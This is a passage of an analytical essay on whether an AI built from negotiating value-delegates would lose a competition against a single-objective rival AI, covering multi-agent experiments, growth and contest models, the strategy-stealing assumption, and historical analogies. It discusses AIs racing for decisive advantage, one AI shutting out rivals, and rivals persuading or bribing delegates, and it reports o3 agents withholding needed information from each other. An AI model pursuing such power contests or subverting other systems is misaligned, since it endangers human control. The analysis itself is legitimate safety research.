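These figures are changes relative to the single agent's success rate. They average −0.3% across all benchmarks and team types, but vary a lot by task. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. The work in the planning game could not be usefully divided like this. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. A team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

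Coordinators had no clear advantage over peers. The overall success rate was 46.3% with a coordinator, 47.7% with peer debate and 46.6% for a single agent. Coordinators were somewhat better at catching mistakes such as contradictions and forgotten facts. If delegates with different values behaved like these agents, a pluralist system would gain little accuracy by putting one of them in charge. But the peers in this experiment had no reason to mislead one another, and a coordinator might help more if delegates had such a reason.

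The cost was clearer in effort than in accuracy. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, peers took 26, and a team with a coordinator took 28. A hybrid, in which agents talked to one another as well as to a coordinator, took 44 and did no better. Some turns happen in parallel, so the delay would be smaller than these numbers suggest. Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the totals:

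turns ≈ 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. This grows a little more slowly than the number of pairs. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, or 22 times as many as for one, but most of the data came from teams of three or four.

Teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, so better models leave less for a team to add. Sun and colleagues found that better models also lose less when they have to talk. Both the gains and the losses from teamwork may therefore shrink as models improve.

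*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) tested deliberation itself. Five small models each drafted an answer to each of 270 questions. In the simplest arrangement, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In the most elaborate, each draft had a defender, and the defenders made opening statements, rebuttals and closing statements before GPT-4o chose. The direct choice had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for the debate, which used about two and a half times as many tokens (the words and word fragments that models process).

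Both sides of this comparison drew on the same five models, so it is closer to comparing a dictator with a parliament than a single agent with a team. One weakness is that GPT-4o also graded the results, so it was judging answers it had picked itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku graded them as a check, it agreed with 68% of the verdicts. The questions also had reference answers, so the judge's job was to recognize a good draft, and the arguments could distract it. When delegates disagree about values, there may be no such answer for a single judge to recognize.

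### Giving the single agent the same budget

Five agents that debate for several rounds use much more computation than one agent that answers once. If the team does better, the reason may be the discussion or just the extra computation. A fairer test gives the single agent a similar amount of computation, for instance by having it answer five times and taking the most common answer.

The two tests can give opposite results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, pooled the results of nine studies. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The debate was therefore 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a single answer, but about 3 points less accurate than the vote.

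Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single agents that could sample repeatedly or had a matched budget. Teams matched or trailed the single agents in 74% of the comparisons. Where the studies explicitly matched budgets, the average gap was only 1.2 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the studies are not a random sample, since six of them set out to test claims about teams sceptically. The nine studies also include some of Kim and colleagues' results, so the two sources are not independent.

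A fixed-objective rival could use the simple vote, because its copies would only have to answer separately and count the answers. The delegates in a moral parliament could also vote without discussion, but they would then miss the compromises that the parliament is meant to produce.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a test in which discussion was supposed to help. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw the same four clues, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six extra clues that favoured the right one. After a debate they were right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The agents had no reason to hide anything, but all five mentioned both of their extra clues in only 6% of cases. A stronger model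 would probably do better, but delegates who see different evidence and start from the same misleading facts could fail in the same way.

### When dividing the work pays

Some teams cost less to run than a single model and also perform better. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team around a coordinator with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The coordinator sent work to three assistants, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The researchers compared this team with a single model four times the coordinator's size that used the same tools directly.

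The team took 7.9 seconds per question and the large model took 32.9. The team's smaller models explain only part of this gap, because the 8-billion-parameter model took 21.8 seconds when it worked alone. The team also saved time because its coordinator worked from a short summary, whereas a lone agent rereads its whole history at every step. At that speed, the team solved 12.7% of GAIA, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, and the large model solved 20.6%. Letting the coordinator reason before acting added only about 0.6 seconds. With the large model also allowed to reason, the team matched it on GAIA at 23.0% and beat it in competition mathematics by 55% to 45%, but was somewhat behind on three other benchmarks.

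Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain why results like these differ so much. Models make more mistakes as the text they have to keep in view gets longer. Dividing a task among agents gives each one less text to keep in view, but information may be lost whenever one agent summarizes its work for the next. Dividing the task helps once the loss from long text is larger than the loss from these summaries.

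Their example is a ledger that an agent checks one transaction at a time. Using their illustrative numbers, the chance that a lone agent gets through L transactions without a mistake is

e^−(0.008L + 0.001L²)

and the chance for a chain of agents that check one transaction each is

e^−(0.0305L − 0.0215).

The lone agent's exponent contains L² because each step adds to what the agent must keep track of, while the chain's exponent grows only in proportion to L.

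| Transactions | Lone agent succeeds | Chain of agents succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |

The chain takes the lead at 22 transactions. Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of loss in a real model and calculated that agents handling five transactions each should overtake a lone agent at about 10 transactions. The divided system did win at 20, 50 and 100, but they tested nothing shorter than 20, so they did not observe the crossover itself.

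Conflicting goals would raise this threshold. Suppose each delegate slants its summary slightly toward its own side, and this doubles the loss at each handoff in the illustration. The chain would then need 42 transactions to overtake the lone agent, while a rival team of copies with one goal would still need only 22. For tasks between those lengths, the rival could benefit from dividing the work when the pluralist system could not.

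Information lost in messages between agents can also undo the benefit of voting. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models agents that vote in small groups, with each group's result passed up to another group, and so on. If each agent is only slightly better than a coin toss and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three agents multiplies their edge over chance by about 1.5. If a message preserves a share g of that edge, each level multiplies it by 1.5g. Adding levels therefore helps only if g is more than two thirds; below that, more levels bring the final vote closer to chance. When agents tend to make the same mistakes, voting helps less and the messages have to be more accurate. The evidence for these thresholds comes from simulations that share the model's assumptions.

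Some teams of agents work without a coordinator. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which agents bid for the right to act, pay one another, and gain or lose wealth according to the outcome. John's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that a group of agents built on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems after practice, compared with 51.9% for a single agent on the same model. In several other tasks, groups of limited agents beat a more powerful model working alone, and performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market such as the auction.

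The researchers have not yet compared these groups with single models given the same amount of computation, so some of the advantage may come from extra computation. The design would also need changes before founders could use it to represent their values. Agents that keep losing money may eventually drop out of the market, and founders are unlikely to accept a merger in which their delegates can go bankrupt. A merged AI could let its delegates bid for jobs while protecting their say over goals.

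A fixed-objective rival could use most of these arrangements too, by giving its copies separate jobs, starting them with short summaries or letting them bid. So the gains from dividing work do not offset the handicap of a pluralist system unless delegates with different values divide the work better than copies would.

### From coordination to disagreement

An experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closer to the situation of delegates. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces held by others. An agent could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy. Each agent was instructed to maximize the group's total revenue but earned revenue only from the tasks it completed itself, so it earned nothing by helping others.

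A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated each half of the exchange separately. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%. When software made the requests and the agents answered them, o3 reached 15%. The o3 agents could do the tasks, but failed mainly because they did not help one another.

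The rules did not reward agents for withholding information. They may have done so just because each had its own revenue. Delegates in a pluralist merged AI would be in a similar position, since each answers for one founder's values. A small bonus for each truthful answer improved cooperation in the models that had withheld information. Such a bonus can work when withholding earns nothing, but a delegate that gains from hiding what it knows would need a bonus at least as large as that gain, and the other delegates might not know how large it is.

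Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed a design for a moral parliament of language models, with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate drafts an answer to a moral question. The other delegates take turns editing that draft to suit their own theories while keeping it acceptable to the rest. Every delegate then scores every edited answer between 0 and 1.

In this design, n delegates produce n drafts, n(n − 1) edits and n² scores, which takes 2n² model calls. Three delegates need 18 calls and ten need 200, where a single agent might need one. The delay grows more slowly because the delegates can edit different drafts at the same time. Drafting takes one stage, editing takes n − 1 and scoring takes one, so three delegates need 4 stages and ten need 11. With plenty of hardware, the delay would matter more than the number of calls. Both would rise if the delegates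 could also bargain over the result.

The system multiplies each score by the weight of the delegate's theory, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. This final step is a fixed weighted sum, but the editing before it gives the delegates a chance to find a compromise.

The published test covered only the scoring. Claude, Bard and ChatGPT were given 40 answers that humans had scored, and then scored 20 new ones from the standpoint of each theory. By the designers' measure, their error was 57.3% lower than that of a baseline that gave a single score. But the baseline was given no examples, which may explain much of the improvement. The test did not measure how often delegates would agree or how good their compromises would be.

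To isolate the effect of disagreement, an experimenter could extend the puzzles that Sun and colleagues used. The same pair of agents would work on the same problem twice, first with a shared goal and then with separate goals and private reasons to want different answers. The difference between the two runs would measure the effect of disagreement. Since there would no longer be one right answer, the experimenter would have to score the share of the possible gains that the agents secured for both sides, along with the tokens and time they used.

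Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem provides a benchmark for one such test. When two delegates bargain over an hour of computing time, as in the earlier example, even the best procedure achieves only 84% of the possible gains. If agents achieved only 60%, poor bargaining would account for the other 24 percentage points, which better models or instructions might recover.

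## When does a small handicap decide a contest?

A system that loses 5% to negotiation might be barely affected, or it might lose everything. Much depends on whether the loss happens once or recurs, and on how the contest rewards a small lead.

### A delay and a drag

Suppose a pluralist system and a fixed-objective rival start out equal, and each can double its resources in a time T. The pluralist system's founders spend an extra period d negotiating before it begins to grow, and from then on it grows as fast as the rival. At any later time t, the rival has 2^(t/T) times its starting resources and the pluralist system has 2^((t − d)/T) times. Dividing the second by the first gives the pluralist system's relative size:

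2^(−d/T)

Since t has cancelled out, the pluralist system stays at the same fraction of its rival's size for as long as both keep growing.

A continuing drag works differently. If negotiation cuts the growth rate by a fraction h, the pluralist system has 2^((1 − h)t/T) times its starting resources, and its relative size is

2^(−ht/T)

which keeps shrinking. With a drag of 5%, it falls to one half after 20 doublings. By then the rival has grown about a million-fold and the pluralist system about half a million-fold.

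Repeated delays add up to a drag. If a system stops growing for one day in every 20 while its delegates argue, h is 5%. After 20 months, the system has lost a month of growth, as much as it would lose in a single month-long negotiation, and the loss continues to rise.

AI time horizons are an example of fast growth. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows the pluralist system's relative size if both sides' resources doubled at that rate.

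| Handicap | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off delay of a week | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| One-off delay of a month | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| One-off delay of six months | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Drag of 5% | 89% | 71% | 50% |
| Drag of 20% | 63% | 25% | 6% |

A time horizon does not measure power, and a model with twice the horizon is not twice as strong. METR (2026) noted that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, and the error bars were about a factor of two in each direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

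The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, whereas accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But economic and military power depend on factories and power stations as well as software, so they would probably double more slowly. In an economy that doubled every 20 years, a 5% drag would take 400 years to halve a system's relative size.

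The puzzle experiments described earlier found that two copies of GPT-5 scored about 6% lower than one. If a loss of that size applied to the research that makes a system grow, it would be a drag on growth, and at METR's rate it would halve the system's size relative to its rival in five years. If the loss only made finished work slightly worse, the system would stay at about 94% of its rival's level. The puzzle scores don't show which scenario is more accurate.

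### Accelerating growth and copying

The delay stays harmless only if growth is steady. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers the period after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Growth might then keep accelerating, and an early lead would keep widening.

Suppose each doubling in a system's size takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. A system that starts one month late is at 94% of its rival's size when the rival completes its first doubling. It is at 79% after the rival's third doubling and 45% after the fifth, because the rival grows more in a month as the doublings speed up. Growth like this would have to stop at some point, but Forethought argues that if it lasted long enough, the leading country could produce more than 99% of the world's output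 if it tried hard to do so.

Copying works in the other direction. *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that Britain once had a monopoly on machinery and America once dominated semiconductors, and that both lost their leads through diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. Copying could also limit a continuing drag on growth to a roughly fixed delay. Suppose the pluralist system loses 5% of a month's growth every month, but also closes 5% of the existing gap each month by copying its rival. Once the gap reaches one month's growth, copying offsets the loss and the gap stops widening. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the pluralist system would settle at 82% of its rival's size.

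This depends on how fast ideas spread. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant thought preventing the spread of technology would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so a country progressing at 100 times the normal speed would not leak its ideas 100 times faster. The example above supports the reply. If both sides grew 100 times faster while copying stayed just as slow, the lag would still be one month, but a month would contain about 28 doublings, and the slower system would be negligible.

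### What the contest rewards

Economists use contest success functions to turn two sides' strengths into their chances of winning. In the best-known one, a side with strength x facing a side with strength y wins with probability

x^m/(x^m + y^m)

*A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* (2012) traces this formula to a 1980 work about spending money to win favours, written by Gordon Tullock, co-author of *The Calculus of Consent*. The exponent m, which de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues call the technology parameter in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), describes how much the contest rewards the stronger side. When m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win.

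| Strength relative to rival | Chance of winning, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 90% | 47% | 45% | 26% |
| 82% (one month late at METR's rate) | 45% | 40% | 13% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 0.1% |

In the contest model, the odds of winning, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are (x/y)^m. Combined with the growth model, this gives odds of 2^(−md/T) for a system that started late by d. The exponent m multiplies the delay, so being one month late when m is 10 gives the same odds as being ten months late when m is 1. It multiplies a drag in the same way. When m is 10, a drag of 5% halves the odds after 2 doublings (about seven months at METR's rate), instead of the 20 it takes when m is 1.

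A market that many sellers can share has a low m. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends setting m = 1 for market competition and for investment in cybersecurity, where a little more effort brings a little more reward. The formula then gives each side's share of the prize, so a company at 90% of its rival's strength would get 47% of the sales. A pluralist AI that depended on such a market for income could tolerate a one-off delay indefinitely. A drag of 5% would do harm more slowly here, but at METR's rate it would reduce the system's share to a third after six years and a fifth after twelve.

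Winner-take-all races have a high m. Examples might include a race for a patent or for a weapon that could disarm everyone else. Combining many small contests can have a similar effect. Suppose two sides compete in 101 separate contests with m = 1, and one side has 90% of the other's strength. If each side keeps what it wins, the weaker side gets about 47% of the prizes. If whoever wins most of the contests takes everything, the weaker side has about a 30% chance of winning it all.

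The formula ignores the difference between attacking and defending, which matters in war. With m at 10, a defender at 90% of the attacker's strength wins 26% of the time. If holding a position multiplies the defender's odds by 4, that rises to 58%. If attacking gives the same advantage instead, the defender's chance falls to 8%, and each side has a reason to strike first. A system that must negotiate internally before it can strike would then be in a poor position. The balance between offense and defense can matter even without a war. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) extends a model by the political scientist James Fearon to calculate how this balance affects states' welfare in both peace and war.

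### Can the slower side copy its rival's strategy?

These models assume that a handicap exists, but a well-known argument in AI safety suggests that differences in values need not create one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the argument to Jessica Taylor, imagined a world where an AI with goals that humans do not share controls 1% of all resources and humans control the rest. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep 99% of the influence on average.

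Christiano's own contribution was to name and examine the premise behind this argument, the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a corresponding strategy that would gain it a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and a group that has not decided what it wants can both start by earning money and buying computers.

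This is encouraging for a pluralist system, whose delegates may take a long time to agree on what they want. If the assumption holds, such a system should keep about half the world's resources if it starts with half.

The assumption requires an equally good strategy to exist, which does not mean that waiting to see what a rival does and then copying it will work. In a duel, it is too late to copy a strategy of shooting first once the other person has fired. Symmetry also fails for small groups, because a majority can copy a minority's strategies but the reverse is not always possible. For example, if most people prefer to deal with others who share their values, a minority that does the same will have fewer partners.

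Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and did not think it was strictly true, but considered it a good enough approximation to work with. One of the eleven is that humans may care about things other than long-run influence. If the AI spends all its resources on gaining influence and the humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with almost 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano expected this to be a one-time advantage. A negotiating system, however, would keep losing share for as long as it diverted part of its income to negotiation while its rival reinvested everything.

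### Values with a built-in advantage

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the assumption may well be false in important ways. He distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. One is an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement would help both. The other arises when some competitors have an advantage because of what they value, and they may have no reason to agree to anything.

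Carlsmith's main example is "locust-like" values, which favour expanding and consuming resources as fast as possible as an end in itself. Suppose a locust-like AI and a paperclip AI are both colonizing galaxies, and burning a galaxy would let either of them reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip AI would hesitate, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips. The locust-like AI would burn it and might reach every later galaxy first. Two paperclip AIs could agree not to waste galaxies this way, but a locust-like AI would have less reason to agree because it values the consumption itself.

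Carlsmith also lists less exotic failures. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, while their competitors may be willing to. Some have to protect fragile humans or spend resources to keep their own values from drifting. Agents that reflect less or are less cautious may also gain an edge, for example by starting on a strategy without asking whether it causes suffering, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

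Carlsmith conceded during questions that the locust example is slightly unfair. A critic who can search all possible values for one that wins is bound to make the assumption look weak, but such values may never arise in practice. There may also be no single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

A reader of the talk raised a different objection, that a locust-like AI could do much less damage if territory in space is easy to defend. The reader put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, and nobody has any experience of it.

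Even if the reader is right, an advantage in defence protects only the territory that a system already holds. The same reader warned that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage those who want to reflect more. If two sides' probes travel at the same speed toward the same galaxy, the side that launches a month later loses it. But if one side's probes are 1% slower, they arrive about 10,000 years later at a galaxy a million light years away. Over such distances, better engines could easily make up for a long negotiation.

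### Which values survive competition?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge was more optimistic in a keynote at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. Millidge was responding to Scott Alexander's worry that intense competition among many AIs would eliminate every value except the drive to gain power and reproduce.

Millidge's first example was plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced the rest. One reason is that energy used for one ability is not available for another, so organisms specialize. Another is frequency-dependent selection. When a species becomes very common, others gain more by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which shrinks the common species' advantage. Millidge compared this to weaker parties forming a coalition against a leader.

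Coalitions can matter a great deal in the contest model. Suppose the leading AI has a strength of 1 and two others have 0.9 each. With m at 10, either one alone would beat the leader only 26% of the time. If they combined their strength fully, they would win more than 99% of the time. As Millidge noted, being more powerful than any single rival is very different from being more powerful than all of them together. A pluralist system with a small handicap could survive in a world with several powers of similar size if the others would work with it.

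Millidge also argued that competition produced many of the values people want to preserve. Friendship helps groups cooperate, and anger helps them punish cheats. But competition produces such values only under certain conditions, such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories and opportunities for mutual gain. AIs might not meet these conditions if one became far stronger than the rest.

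A simulation by De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues offers modest support. It placed 10,000 simple agents on a grid, where each could cooperate with its neighbours, exploit them or fight them for resources. Agents tended to copy more successful neighbours. With fighters present, cooperation survived even when the temptation to exploit was strong enough that exploiters would otherwise have taken over. But fighters only moved resources around, and if no cooperators remained, everyone eventually ran out.

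Several readers of Millidge's talk were unconvinced. One pointed out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished between caring about friends for their own sake and being friendly because it is useful. A capable AI of the second kind would betray its allies as soon as cooperation stopped being useful. Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness but does not always.

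These replies are strong objections to the hope that competition will make AIs kind. They are weaker against the narrower claim that competition need not leave a single winner, which must be true for a slower system to survive.

Millidge also pointed out that minds think more slowly as they get bigger, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star, would be several light-minutes across and might have one thought every few minutes. A large fixed-objective rival would face this limit too. But a negotiation needs several rounds of messages, so delegates spread across the sphere would lose more time than a rival that could decide after one round.

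### Which failures come from negotiating?

Locust-like values would threaten a pluralist system, but they would also threaten a paperclip AI with one fixed objective, because its objective also requires keeping the galaxies it reaches. Similarly, any fixed-objective AI that cared about humans would have the burden of protecting them because they are fragile, so negotiation causes neither problem.

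Carlsmith's point about less reflective agents applies much more directly. Both systems have to think about facts, such as which engine works best, but only the pluralist system also has to keep discussing what it wants. A rival that never reopens that question saves time on every decision. Agents with simple goals may also find it easier to join forces, as in Ngo's example of royal marriages. Christiano listed this point, which came from Dai, among the eleven failures, but expected other agents to coordinate well enough that it would not be a serious problem.

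Prohibitions can rule out more strategies for a negotiating system than for any of its members. Suppose the system has ten delegates, each of whom would independently rule out 5% of the useful strategies. If every delegate has a veto, only about 60% of the strategies remain. A rival could use the full set, and negotiating faster would not recover the missing 40%. Under majority rule, almost all the strategies would remain, because six delegates would seldom object to the same one.

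Continuing negotiation also makes the merged AI vulnerable to outsiders. Christiano worried that if an AI's goals depend on what a person wants, an opponent can change the goals by persuading the person. A rival could similarly try to persuade or bribe delegates, and it might need to win over only one that held a veto. Founders could limit the delegates' contact with outsiders, but the delegates would then find it harder to learn from outsiders or make deals with them.

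Expansion to other stars would require further negotiation. A branch there would have to act alone for years between messages, so the delegates would need to agree on who is represented in it and check that the balance will last. A fixed-objective rival could send a copy of itself and would only have to make sure that the copy's goal stays the same. If the delegates renegotiated for every new branch, they would delay expansion each time. Agreeing on a standard design for all branches could reduce this to a single delay.

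For much ordinary work, the delegates have little to negotiate. If they all want more computing power, they can buy it just as a rival would and argue later about how to use it. They are more likely to disagree when a strategy is risky, breaks one founder's rules or gives another founder control of the proceeds. A race to build a decisive weapon could involve all three, and because the winner might take everything, even a short delay could lose the merged AI the contest.

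## What does a pluralist system gain in return?

The delegates in a pluralist system can catch one another's mistakes, and outsiders may trust the system more than they would trust a single decision-maker. These benefits could offset part of the handicap, but they matter less in a contest if a fixed-objective rival can get them without negotiating.

### Efficiency and robustness

Ngo distinguishes centralized agents from distributed ones, whose parts have more autonomy. In Ngo's view, centralized agents are more efficient and distributed agents are more robust, meaning they perform well even in situations nobody predicted. Robustness is hard to define formally because nobody can list those situations in advance.

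Distributed agents may be harder to subvert. If a group relies on a leader, an attacker only has to impersonate or control that leader. Suppose a system has five delegates, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of subverting each one. Under majority rule, the attacker needs three of them, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. If every delegate has a veto, this protection is lost, because the attacker needs only one delegate to block every decision, and the chance of subverting at least one is about 41%.

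In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo hopes for "coalitional" agents that are both robust and efficient, with goals that act as parts bargaining in their own interests. Nobody outside the agent enforces the parts' agreements, but an agent that breaks its past promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. One of Ngo's examples is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against the benefits of central power ever since.

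The parts would also need to trust one another. Ngo thinks that shared rules of conduct, such as honesty, can create trust between parts that want different things, as when people in a small town leave payment in an honesty box. Dai thinks self-interest is enough to explain the honesty box, because a neighbour might see a theft and the thief would lose far more in reputation than the goods are worth. If Dai is right, delegates may stop being honest when the stakes are high and the system most needs their honesty.

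Ngo also warns against letting many parts weigh in on every decision. This can lead to what the economist Robin Hanson calls organizational rot, in which the boundaries between departments break down and the organization works less and less well. Giving each delegate its own area might help, but somebody would occasionally have to redraw the areas, and the delegates might not trust whoever did it. One reader suggested that the real damage comes from people competing to get around the boundaries, in which case letting every delegate speak openly might reduce the rot.

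Another reader doubted that distributed systems can last. They argued that a single centralized agent is a stable outcome and a world of many powerful AIs is not, because the first AI able to stop the others from advancing would do so. If two AIs reached that level together, they would cooperate against the rest. But this argument is about how many powers survive and doesn't address how the survivor makes its decisions. The two cooperating AIs might even form a pluralist merged AI. If the reader is right, though, speed matters more, because the first AI to reach that level could shut out everyone else.

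### How many judges should approve?

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, modelled how organizations catch mistakes. An organization has to choose among projects, some good and some bad. Each judge approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and tells the others only the verdict. If p is the chance that one judge approves a project, then the chance that it goes ahead is

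p² if two judges must both approve, and p(2 − p) if either can approve it alone.

Sah and Stiglitz call the stricter rule a hierarchy and the looser one a polyarchy. The names can be misleading here, because a pluralist AI could use either rule. Two delegates who each have a veto, for example, are following the stricter one.

The table assumes that p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.3 and the judges make their mistakes independently. In the last column, half of the projects are good, a good one earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. Perfect judgment would then earn 0.5 per project.

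| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Average gain per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% | 0.250 |
| Two judges, both must approve | 64% | 9% | 0.275 |
| Two judges, either can approve | 96% | 51% | 0.225 |
| Three judges, majority vote | 90% | 22% | 0.340 |
| Two pairs, one pair must agree | 87% | 17% | 0.349 |

The two-judge rules give different results only when the judges disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether projects with a split verdict are worth doing. Here the judges split on 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones, so it is better to reject those projects. In general, letting either judge approve is better when

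a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂)

where a is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good one and x₂ is the loss from a bad one. With half the projects good, the looser rule wins if a good project earns more than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses. It would suit cheap experiments, where a failure costs little and one success can pay for many of them.

The stricter rule is most useful when a single mistake could destroy the system. Suppose a system considers ten plans, any of which would destroy it. One judge would reject all ten only 3% of the time, whereas two judges who must both approve a plan would do so 39% of the time. A 5% drag on growth is mild by comparison, since it takes 20 doublings to halve a system's relative size.

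More judges can reduce both kinds of error at once. Four judges in two pairs approve more good projects and fewer bad ones than one judge does. Four such groups combined in the same way, 16 judges in all, approve 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough layers, even very fallible judges would screen perfectly, and that only the cost prevents this.

Sah and Stiglitz's basic model leaves out the time that each extra level takes. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, lists the hours spent on decisions among the drawbacks of committees. Whether those hours are worth spending depends on whether projects or judges are scarce. Three judges voting together earn 0.34 per project, 36% more than one judge earns. But if there are plenty of projects and too few judges, the three would do better to review separate projects and earn 0.75 in the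 same time.

All the judges in this model want the organization to succeed, so the results show the value of having several judges even when they share a goal. Delegates with different values might do worse, because one could reject a good project to gain something elsewhere.

### Do pluralist states lose wars?

Democracies are a test case with real conflicts of interest. Their leaders have to keep the consent of many groups, while some dictators can decide almost alone. Many writers, from Thucydides, who described how Sparta defeated democratic Athens, to those of the Cold War, expected needing this consent to be a weakness in war.

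Lake (1992), in *Powerful Pacifists*, argued that democracies are more likely to win wars against autocracies. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, repeated the count with newer data on wars since 1815. By Lake's method, which looks at states above a threshold on a democracy index, democracies won 23 of 28 wars, or 82%. By the method of the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, which counts wins by the more democratic side, Desch found 36 wins in 51 wars, or 71%. According to Stam's figures for 1816 to 1987, given in the Miller Center's *Democracies have an edge in fighting wars*, democracies won about 76% of their wars and other states about 46%, and democracies won 93% of the wars they started.

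Lake argued that democratic governments take less from their societies for their own benefit, which leaves the country richer and better able to fight. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, rejected the ideas that democracies win because they are richer or because they come to one another's aid. They argued that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win, because they can lose office over a failed one, and that soldiers from democratic societies show more initiative.

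Reiter (2010) adds in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* that elected leaders get better information, because a free press exposes bad plans and officers can give leaders bad news without fear of punishment. A government that must convince its cabinet, legislature and public before attacking follows something like the rule that both judges must approve.

Desch doubts that democracy caused these victories, because many of the wars were badly matched. The Second World War counts as a single democratic victory in Lake's data, but the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany, and the Allies had a 13 to 1 advantage over Japan in iron and steel. In the spring of 1940, Germany was about as strong as Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands combined, and the democracies lost within weeks. Desch removed the wars that were not fair tests, and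 the more democratic side won 12 of the remaining 21. Nine of the 21 involved a clearly democratic state, and democracies won six.

These samples are too small to settle the question. If democracy made no difference, the more democratic side would still win at least 12 of 21 wars about a third of the time. But if its true chance of winning each war were 71%, it would win 12 or fewer about 13% of the time, so Desch's count does not rule out a real advantage either.

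Desch also reran one of Reiter and Stam's statistical models and found that democracy had one of the smallest effects on the outcome, far below terrain and military power. This is weaker evidence against a democratic advantage than it looks, because the figure for democracy is the effect of moving one point on a 21-point scale. Each point adds about 2.7 percentage points to the chance of winning for a state that starts a war and about 2.5 for a target, so a ten-point difference could matter a great deal. If the figure for targets is right, careful choice of wars cannot fully explain the advantage, since targets do not choose their wars. But when the model used only the fair tests, Desch found no sign that democracies were better at choosing wars.

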